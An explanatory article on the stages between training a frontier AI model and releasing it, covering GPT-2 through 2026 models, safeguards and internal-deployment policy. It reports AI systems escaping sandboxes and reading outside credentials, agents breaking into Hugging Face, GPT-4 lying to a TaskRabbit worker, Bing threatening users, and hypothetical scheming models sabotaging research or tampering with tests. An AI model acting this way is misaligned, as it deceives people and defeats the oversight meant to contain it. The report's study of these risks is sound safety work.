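# How frontier AI capabilities move from internal use to partner previews and public release

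## The stages between a training run and a public product

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google finishes training one, its own staff usually use it before it goes on sale. A small group of outside organisations often gets access next. The general public gets access last, usually to a version that refuses some requests.

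Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, followed roughly this path in 2026. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February. It also gave outside groups, including government organisations, access for risk testing, and in April it let a small number of partners use the model for defensive cybersecurity only, according to the model's system card (a developer's published report on a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards). The public first got access to a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a later model with safeguards that send queries on some topics to a weaker model, according to the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

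### From raw model to product

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds a neural network a huge amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts text well. The training run for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). During training, the team saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. The raw model has broad abilities but may ignore instructions or produce harmful text. It can only continue the text it is given, and hardly anyone outside the training team uses it.

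Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The developer shows the model examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The scores may come from human raters, other AI models or a check on whether a piece of software runs. The model can also do more at this stage, because it has to execute code to practise programming, and some training tasks involve tools with a path to the internet. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused the frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use such tools. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. A model can therefore do damage outside the company before any employee has used it for ordinary work.

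Developers also create different versions of a model during post-training. They keep a helpful-only version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests, mainly for testing, because when a model refuses a question about weapons, testers can't tell whether it could have answered. Anthropic used such a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 to test how well the model could run an online influence campaign. It scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of manipulation risk, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model classes the result as inconclusive because the test appears to have hit its ceiling and its targets were simulated people.

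Alongside this work, teams internally test several checkpoints for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, typically inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain the model's actions. For its November 2026 models, Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them solvable only by escaping it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of these scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement in five months, but Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

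Internal deployment means use by the developer's own staff and systems. It may start with a few teams and spread to the whole company, and the model's permissions vary by developer. An internal model can have access that no customer's copy has, including to the developer's own code and servers. Before using Mythos Preview widely inside the company, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review, a check for unintended behaviour, because it feared damage to internal infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the review came before broader "agentic" use, in which the model takes actions with tools. The safeguards OpenAI lists for Astra include encrypted checkpoints, monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block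 internal use.

Limited internal use also tests a model, sometimes better than formal evaluations do. OpenAI gave a small group of staff monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, the one that disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. They encountered unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, and strengthened the model and its safeguards before restoring access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The episode could also mean that the model reached its first users with faults nobody had looked for.

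Outside evaluation usually overlaps with internal use. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR (an evaluation organisation) and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. Outside testers may get a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. They also work in closed environments, though these are not always secure. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in the sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

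A partner preview gives the model to a limited set of outside organisations that the developer has chosen or a government has approved. The model can then reach whatever those organisations connect it to, such as their source code. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to select vetted customers in one access tier and planned to admit the tier's other approved customers over the following weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says access widens in stages so that each group of users supplies data on usage and risks before the next, larger group is admitted.

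Public release opens the model to any registered or paying customer who accepts the terms of use. It can come very soon after a preview. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to get access "in the coming days", while OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers.

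### Three layers of safeguards

In post-training, the developer includes examples of requests the model should refuse. The model's parameters then encode this behaviour, so a chatbot can decline to give bomb-making instructions without help from another program. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, however, that safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place, so further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, can undo it, and clever rewording (a "jailbreak") can get round it. Training harder against jailbreaks can also make a model so cautious that it declines ordinary medical questions.

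Developers add safeguard classifiers and monitoring around the model. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags as dangerous. For example, if the owner of a small web shop asks Claude Fable 5.2 to run a penetration test (a mock attack) on her own site, the classifier flags the topic and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. When Fable 5 launched in June, such switches occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic admitted that some would affect harmless requests. By November, in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% less often than its predecessor. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are just as robust, though this is the company's own judgement. Monitoring covers many conversations and can detect a harmful project that a user has split into innocent-looking steps. It needs records, so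 Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* requires customers to accept 30 days of data retention by default.

Access controls, which include identity checks, usage limits and bans, determine who may use the model and how much. Self-employed security testers who want OpenAI's less restricted service have to prove their identity and sign a legal attestation. Since 1 September 2026, they have also needed a hardware security key, a small physical device that prevents anyone from logging in with a stolen password alone. Ordinary users face daily message limits and can have their accounts closed for repeated abuse.

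Developers loosen some of these layers when they can rely more on others. With verified access, for example, the developer relaxes the classifiers or trains the model to refuse fewer requests, and relies on knowing who the user is.

### One question, three configurations

A researcher has found a flaw in a widely used program and asks an AI model for code that proves the flaw can be exploited. Defenders need such code to convince the vendor and check the repair, but a criminal could use it to break in.

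A helpful-only version of a model answers as well as it can, so its answers are the closest measure of the capabilities the training produced. Few people other than the developer's testers and some outside evaluators see those answers.

With verified access, the researcher uses Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's programme for vetted security teams. The cyber classifiers do not block her request, and she probably gets her code. However, the model is still trained to refuse some requests. In Anthropic's tests, the preceding version, Mythos 5.1, refused plainly malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but still helped with work that could serve attack or defence. The Mythos 5.1 system card says in one place that the model has "no safeguards" and in another that it has "more permissive" ones; the test results fit the second description.

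As a member of the public she uses Fable 5.2. The request counts as exploit generation, the classifier blocks it, and Opus 4.8 replies.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so verified users and public users are using the same trained parameters. (The helpful-only version is a related model that was trained differently.) Fable and Mythos differ in what happens to a question before it reaches the model, or to the answer afterwards. Outside the blocked topics, there is almost no difference. On a benchmark of computer-based scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened.

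OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed a set of such requests, which covered developing exploits, bypassing logins and similar advanced work. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, completed 1.5% of them in the public configuration and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, a verified-access tier for defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only to users with the higher Daybreak Red clearance, completed 95.0%.

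OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* documentation lists GPT-5.6 Sol as the tier's default model, so verified users had the same general model with the outer guardrails removed. On these requests, removing the guardrails moved the result only from 1.5% to 2.0%, because the refusals came from the model's parameters. OpenAI had to train the model further to remove them, so GPT-5.6-Cyber has different parameters, and the jump to 95% does not measure what access rules alone can do. OpenAI also wrote the test and filled it with high-risk requests, so the 2.0% does not show how well Daybreak Blue handles routine defensive work.

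A model can complete a request but do it poorly. In another OpenAI test, where models had to find vulnerabilities and write a good report on them, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model.

Tools and computing budget also affect what a model can do. A model that can only write text gives the researcher draft code that may not work. If it has a sandbox to run the code in, it can read the error, correct the code and try again. With a copy of the target program, it can also look for further flaws. OpenAI includes this condition in its risk rating for Astra. The model reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework, because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access" (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

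Budget means how long the model may keep trying. In one test, a model must build a full exploit from a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber with a limit of 300 turns (a turn is one round of acting and reading the result), but the gap narrowed with 600. A claim that one model is more capable than another is incomplete unless it states the safeguards, tools and budget each model had.

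### Why developers do not release at once

Safety testing takes time, and most developers have promised not to release models without it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve companies and found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them. Under OpenAI's policy, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Developers can also withhold a model when their policies don't require it. Anthropic stresses that its policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from the public.

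Fixing faults adds to the delay. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra came out some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because the company then took extra time over safety. Tuning classifiers also takes time, and a developer in a hurry can launch before finishing, which leaves customers to deal with more false alarms. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters strictly to launch quickly and planned to reduce the false alarms later.

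The cost of serving a model limits how many people can use it. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* notes that Fable 5 went on sale at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Version 5.2 was cheaper still, with output up to 30% faster. Prices are indirect evidence of serving cost, since a company may set them for other reasons.

A rival's launch gives a developer a reason to release its own model sooner, but competition can also be a reason to wait. Anyone who can query a model can collect its answers and train a cheaper one on them, a practice called distillation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI report attempts at it. A developer also loses less by waiting because its staff can keep using the model. Before Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were on sale, they had helped Anthropic's engineers complete software migrations that the company says would otherwise have been infeasible.

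Legal duties are the newest reason for the time between training and release. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers for their models. Neither requires a licence, so developers still choose when to launch, but the assessments add to the work before release.

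## Staged releases and long private testing, 2019 to 2024

### GPT-2: four versions in nine months

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. The model could continue an opening sentence for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. AI researchers at the time usually published a trained model with the paper about it. OpenAI published the paper and a version with less than a tenth of the parameters, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company was concerned people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abuse. The company called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

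OpenAI staff had already been experimenting with GPT-2 during 2018, according to Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews. A senior member of the company remembered people telling him not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year he sat in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and was alarmed at how good the model had become. No published OpenAI document dates the first internal use, so the length of this private testing period is known only from what staff recalled later.

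The same interviews show that fear of misuse was only part of the motive. OpenAI's policy staff also wanted to set a precedent while the stakes were low, because they expected much stronger models within a few years. In January 2019, a Google team had published a post about a related design that listed generating long, realistic articles as an exciting application. OpenAI expected Google to release such a system in the ordinary way and wanted to frame the subject first, so it brought its announcement forward.

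In its February post, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it named the plan "staged release" and began publishing larger versions at intervals.

| Date in 2019 | Version open to everyone | Access for selected partners |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | None announced |
| May | 355 million | The two larger versions |
| August | 774 million | The full model, at four research organisations |
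| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | No longer needed |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

The intervals between releases were meant for research. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believe machine-written news. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples beforehand, as a propagandist would, so the 72% figure reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. A later Cornell survey compared the model sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model, since most of the added persuasiveness was already public.

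The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism further trained GPT-2 on four sets of ideological texts (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist), producing models that wrote propaganda for each ideology. The University of Oregon worked on probes for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can still recognise GPT-2's output after the model has had further training on specialised text.

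OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but a detector with that accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms when synthetic text is rare. On a platform with 10,000 posts, 100 of them synthetic, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 95 synthetic posts but also flag 495 human-written ones, so about five in six of its alarms would be false. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. It still published the detector in November, and conceded that this would help people who wanted to evade it.

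The follow-up report, led by OpenAI's Irene Solaiman as first author, came out with the August release. It recommended using both staged release and research partnerships in future. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the report found no attempts at malicious use and several good uses, including code completion and grammar help. By November OpenAI still had "no strong evidence of misuse". That counts for little because GPT-2's text was so hard to detect, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

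### The charge of exaggeration

Many academics who worked on language thought the affair was publicity. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, wrote within days of the announcement that the work was good but ordinary, the kind of advance one would expect from any of dozens of laboratories in a month or two. He objected that withholding one model achieves nothing if everyone else is about to build it, and that a splashy press release is a bad way to open a serious discussion. He did not deny the risk, and had himself trained networks to fake product reviews in 2015.

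The digital-rights group EFF complained that a few journalists got access to the full model before researchers did, which produced headlines about a robot apocalypse while nobody independent could check the claims. It also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means telling a software vendor about a flaw and publishing once the vendor has fixed it. No vendor can fix society's exposure to fake text, and OpenAI had set no publication date. The later releases and the four research partnerships met part of this criticism, though EFF had asked for access for academics in general.

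The magazine The Gradient published an appeal, *Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, and then a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which disputed the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that training such a model in a month would cost about $50,000 in rented hardware, perhaps double with trial and error. He expected a copy to take at least a couple of months to appear, which would give people time to prepare. But a foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford $100,000, while the small groups who might build defences could not. Howard said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

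OpenAI replied that it had never claimed to be the only one able to build GPT-2. In its February post, OpenAI had said that others could reproduce the results and that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was producing some. Practicing for high-stakes research does not require a dangerous model, so this answers the complaint that GPT-2 was too weak to justify the fuss, but not the complaint about the press campaign.

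By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One replicator, an undergraduate named Connor Leahy, had used about $43,000 worth of free computing time from Google and planned to publish his model. A call with Clark did not quite change his mind, but he dropped the plan after Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argued to him that GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless but that a habit of caution would matter for later systems.

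Two graduates of Brown University published a copy of the full-size GPT-2 in August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced it, and Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. The Brown team used free computing time from Google worth about $500,000, though one of the two thought a careful person could make the copy for under $10,000. He told Shevlane that Google was so generous because large language models then ran most easily on its own chips, and published copies of GPT-2 advertised those chips. Google therefore had a commercial reason to fund the copying that OpenAI was trying to slow down.

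Several companies nevertheless went along with OpenAI. Hugging Face said it would not publish a bigger model before OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought the fears were overblown but still released only a 345-million-parameter version of its model. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published only the code. An OpenAI interviewee said Nvidia withheld the parameters to avoid bad press. Withholding GPT-2 kept models of its strength off the open internet for about half a year, partly because other companies cooperated. The same interviewee admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the last version of GPT-2.

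### GPT-3: access without the parameters

A developer cannot take back a model once someone has downloaded it. OpenAI's licence for GPT-2 asked people to use the model "responsibly" but did not define the word, and Shevlane knew of no attempt to enforce the request.

OpenAI gave outsiders access to GPT-3 differently, through an application programming interface (API) that it opened in June 2020. A customer's software sent text to OpenAI's servers and got the model's continuation back, while the model's 175 billion parameters stayed on those servers. OpenAI could see the requests, limit their number and cut off a customer who broke the rules. Developers applied through a waiting list, and OpenAI admitted them gradually and reviewed what they wanted to build. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021.

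OpenAI had released GPT-2 to everyone in stages, starting with a weak model and moving to stronger ones, but it gave the strong version of GPT-3 to a few people first and then to more. It could now correct a mistake by narrowing access again, which it could not do once a model had been published online. Outsiders would also find it much harder to undermine the arrangement by training their own version, because GPT-3 took at least ten times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, more than a student could get as a favour.

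OpenAI said at the launch that an API would let it respond to misuse and would fund further research, and that most customers could not have run so large a model themselves. Each of these reasons favours an API, so choosing one is weak evidence of how much safety influenced the decision. Academics could query GPT-3, but they could not examine its inner workings or keep a fixed copy for later comparison.

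Solaiman, who had since left OpenAI, set out six levels of release, from closed to open, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In a fully closed release, only the developer can use the system. The next three levels are gradual release, as with GPT-2, hosted access, where people use the model through a website, and API access, as with GPT-3. A downloadable model gives outsiders the parameters, and a fully open one also gives them the training data and code. Developers have more control over misuse of more closed systems, but fewer outsiders can audit them.

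A model does not always stay at the release level its developer picks. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the parameters, but someone leaked them 12 days after the service opened. Solaiman also noted that stages have no standard length, and that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

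### GPT-4: seven months in private

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. According to its system card, training had finished in August 2022. Shlegeris, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research, also puts the interval between the end of pre-training and release at about seven months in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* During that interval, on 30 November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, an older model that its staff already knew was well behind their best.

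OpenAI spent much of the interval on outside testing and further training. From August 2022 it recruited more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security to try to get dangerous or false answers from the model. They tested early versions first, then versions with more safeguards, and OpenAI used their findings in training. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the group leaned towards people with ties to Western, English-speaking institutions, which probably affected the risks they looked for.

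One of the testers, the Alignment Research Center (whose evaluation team later became METR), tested whether GPT-4 could act on its own to gather money and computing power, copy itself and avoid shutdown. The testers connected the model to a program that let it run code and reason in steps. In one episode, the model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and messaged a worker on the freelance site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, and the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers still judged it ineffective at the overall task. But they had not trained the model for that task and did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts.

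The system card compares two versions of the model. GPT-4-early was trained to follow instructions but had few safeguards, which makes it a forerunner of today's helpful-only models. GPT-4-launch was trained further to refuse harmful requests. When testers asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version listed methods and the launch version declined. OpenAI chose the printed examples, so they illustrate the change but don't measure its size.

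OpenAI trained GPT-4's refusals using human ratings and an additional signal from GPT-4 itself. It gave a copy of the model a request, an answer and a written rubric, and the copy sorted the answer into a category, such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or an answer with forbidden content. Training rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and also for answering harmless ones, to keep it from becoming overcautious.

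OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. On sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, it followed OpenAI's policy 29% more often. On a standard set of prompts that tend to provoke abusive language, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Because these figures compare a new model with an older one, part of the difference may come from GPT-4 understanding requests better.

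The technical report has two better comparisons that isolate the effect of post-training. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after it, so its knowledge was practically unchanged. But its confidence became a less accurate guide to whether its answers were right. The probability it assigned to an answer differed from its actual success rate by an average of 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points afterwards. The public version was safer to talk to but still open to jailbreaks, so OpenAI combined the training with monitoring and usage rules.

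On 7 February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented a new version of its search engine Bing with a chat function, open to people on a waiting list. Microsoft said only that it ran on an OpenAI model more powerful than the one in ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them or declared its love. On 17 February Microsoft limited chats to five turns per session. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using an early version for five weeks.

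Bing's users therefore waited about six months, and they did not know which model they were talking to. GPT-4 went to a business partner and its customers before OpenAI had published any account of the model's risks. OpenAI's long testing had not prevented the trouble, because Microsoft had put the model into a different product with its own instructions.

OpenAI said much less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-2. The technical report gives both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, details a rival would need to copy it. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 in 2023, whereas four years earlier it had published the GPT-2 paper but withheld the model.

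### o1 and o3

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full version that December. The model had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and it did much better than earlier models in mathematics and programming. Shlegeris writes that OpenAI kept it secret for ten months.

The September date is documented, but the ten-month figure is Shlegeris's inference. He counts from November 2023, when the press reported that OpenAI had a project called Q* that showed promise on mathematical problems, and he assumes that Q* was an early form of o1. Many observers make the same plausible assumption, but OpenAI has not published when the project first produced a working model. An early research system that solves school mathematics is also a long way from a finished model that staff use for their work. Ten months is a fair estimate of how long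 OpenAI kept the method to itself, but the release lag of o1 as a finished model was probably shorter. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly believed its competitors already knew the method, in which case it did not intend to be as secretive as it was.

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, when it presented the model's test results and invited safety researchers to apply for early access. It released a smaller version, o3-mini, on 31 January 2025 and the full model on 16 April, 117 days after the announcement. By then, government institutes in Britain and the United States had also begun to test some models before release.

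Safety testing and product planning each account for some of those 117 days. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. In April he reversed this, partly because combining everything had proved harder than expected. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles on which o3 had done strikingly well in December, reported that OpenAI had confirmed the version released in April was a different model, adapted for use in products. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long that version had existed before its release.

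### Gradual release and the pressure to hurry

Developers still said in 2024 that they believed in gradual release, but they meant something different. In 2019, OpenAI had used staged release to hold a model back while others studied it. In his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued for releasing successively stronger systems so that people and institutions had time to adapt. On this view, a long private period is itself a risk because it leads to a bigger jump in capability at release. The argument is reasonable, and it is also convenient for a company that earns money from each release.

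Some developers drew the opposite conclusion. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up the race by showing off new abilities. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Its rivals' releases had removed most of the benefit of waiting. Ilya Sutskever, one of the researchers behind GPT-2, went further in June 2024 when he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that intended to sell nothing until it had built a safe system more capable than any human.

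Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI asked professional forecasters how the launch might cause other developers to hurry. They predicted that delaying it another six months and publicizing it more quietly would both reduce this effect. OpenAI reported the predictions in the system card but still launched in March. By then, Google had announced its chatbot Bard, and Microsoft had shown the new Bing a day after Google's announcement.

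Shlegeris thinks that competition has since made such long waits rare, and that companies now tend to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. He doubts that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. He is a well-connected outsider and gives no series of dates to support this view. He expects the trend to reverse if one company gains a clear lead, for instance because its models are speeding up its own research. That company would have more reason to keep its best model for its own staff instead of selling it.

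## Internal use becomes a subject of safety policy and law, 2025 to 2026

### Harm before release

Most safety policies in early 2025 focused on the public release of a model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind planned their tests for dangerous abilities around release, and outside evaluators, including METR, did much of their work then too. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a model can do serious harm while it is still inside the company, so a test just before release can come too late.

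Testing products like cars and toys before sale works because the main danger is to the buyer. METR agrees that some AI risks follow this pattern, such as customers using a model for cybercrime, and it wants companies to keep testing before release. But a developer can also endanger people who never use its product, just by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. Researchers must secure dangerous pathogens from the start, and METR wants developers to do the same with models that could automate AI research or help build advanced bioweapons.

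Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, extended the argument in April 2025 with *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. Like Shlegeris, they thought a company has a reason not to release a model that speeds up its own research. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do their work may be worth more to its developer than to any customer. The leading company could then use such a model to widen its lead.

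A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, may have the tools to act on those goals when it is used inside the company. METR's examples are sabotaging research, copying its own parameters to outside computers, and persuading or coercing people to help it. Stix and colleagues worry most about "scheming", in which a model hides what it is doing. In their scenario, the company unknowingly assigns a scheming model to AI research, perhaps including safety research, and the model gains access to more and more of the company's resources. It could then tamper with the training data or the tests for the next model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes this step in more detail. The model may therefore have influenced both the product and its pre-release tests before anyone runs them. This was all hypothetical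 in April 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Stix and colleagues admit that outsiders know very little about how companies use AI internally.

Theft becomes possible as soon as training has produced parameters worth stealing. METR points out that this risk is unusually hard to reverse. A company can stop misuse by customers if it closes public access, and misuse by staff if it ends internal use, but halting a training run leaves the parameters on its servers, where they can still be stolen. METR therefore wants developers to secure their existing models before they train stronger ones.

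It is less clear that theft makes internal models more dangerous than public ones. Delaney and colleagues think that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one, and possibly harder. METR concedes that secrecy gives some protection, since a thief may not know that the model exists. There is still a case for securing models early, because a stolen internal model may be stronger than anything on the market and may not yet have been tested for dangerous capabilities.

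Even without a hacker or a faulty model, an employee might misuse a powerful system for ideological or practical reasons, perhaps using a version that never refuses. METR adds that society probably does not want a few people to decide in secret how to use such systems. This worry about concentrated power later became central to the dispute over release. Earlier capability tests would show a company how much damage an employee could do but would not prevent it, so METR recommends monitoring internal use.

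The public also loses time to prepare. METR's example is an image generator without safeguards that can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who don't know that such a generator exists may believe a shocking photograph that they could otherwise have distrusted. METR addresses the concern that publicity also informs attackers by pointing to the practice for software flaws, where the finder reports a flaw responsibly without immediately announcing it to the world. A company could publish its rules for internal use and disclose dangerous capabilities without revealing everything about the model.

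METR wanted companies, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Stix and colleagues also wanted tests for scheming at that point, and they proposed controls for the period afterwards. Staff would get different levels of access according to need. A team would supervise internal use day to day, and a board would oversee it. The company would write a system card before internal deployment, show it to cleared employees and government agencies, and prepare emergency plans with governments. Stix and colleagues borrowed from the rules for biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, where harm can also spread fast and be impossible to undo. They addressed all these recommendations to the companies, which were free to ignore them.

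### The same model with different powers

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), by MIT researchers Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, explains why test results for a public product may not apply to the version used inside the company. It compares internal and external systems by their configuration, the access people have to them and the work the systems do.

Configuration covers both missing safeguards and added tools. An internal research system built from the same model as a public chatbot might read private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. Kwon and Casper write that companies often use helpful-only versions, which never refuse, for research and development because they are more useful there and the users are employees rather than strangers. They cite OpenAI's account of a safety-testing exercise with Anthropic, which is better evidence for the use of helpful-only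 models in testing than in everyday work.

Some employees, unlike customers who use an API, can change the model's standing instructions, its behavioural guidelines and the tools it connects to. A malicious employee could redirect the system towards a harmful goal, and a careless one could do so by accident with a badly written instruction. Internal systems may also call on other AI systems, and the combination can behave in ways that no test of a single model would have revealed.

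Internal work is often more sensitive as well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. Elon Musk announced that his company's model, Grok, would read every post on X and watch every video, over 100 million a day, to decide what to show each user. Such a system affects millions of people who never open a chatbot. Both figures come from public statements by executives, whose companies have commercial reasons to make them, and outsiders have little other evidence. Purely internal failures also don't prompt the user complaints and press coverage that follow when a public model misbehaves.

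### What companies told a survey

In a summer 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers what they required before "broad internal deployment". OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered. xAI had no formal risk-management requirements for internal use. Zhipu had formal requirements, but they were less strict than those for external release. OpenAI pointed to its Preparedness Framework's rule on safeguards during development, which covers models at the "Critical" level or forecast to reach it.

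OpenAI added that it had no model at that level, so the duty did not yet apply to any of its models. Astra became the first to reach it in September 2026. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), the framework also applies to any internal agent that substantially advances the capability frontier.

The survey also listed five safeguards for companies to tick. xAI ticked one, keeping records of all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. Zhipu (Z.ai) ticked all five, including limits on helpful-only models, a search of all internal interactions for abnormal activity, and live monitoring that can edit suspicious output. A year later, the institute's reviewers gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment. That grade covers much more than internal use, but it is a reason not to treat a list of ticked boxes as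 a measure of quality.

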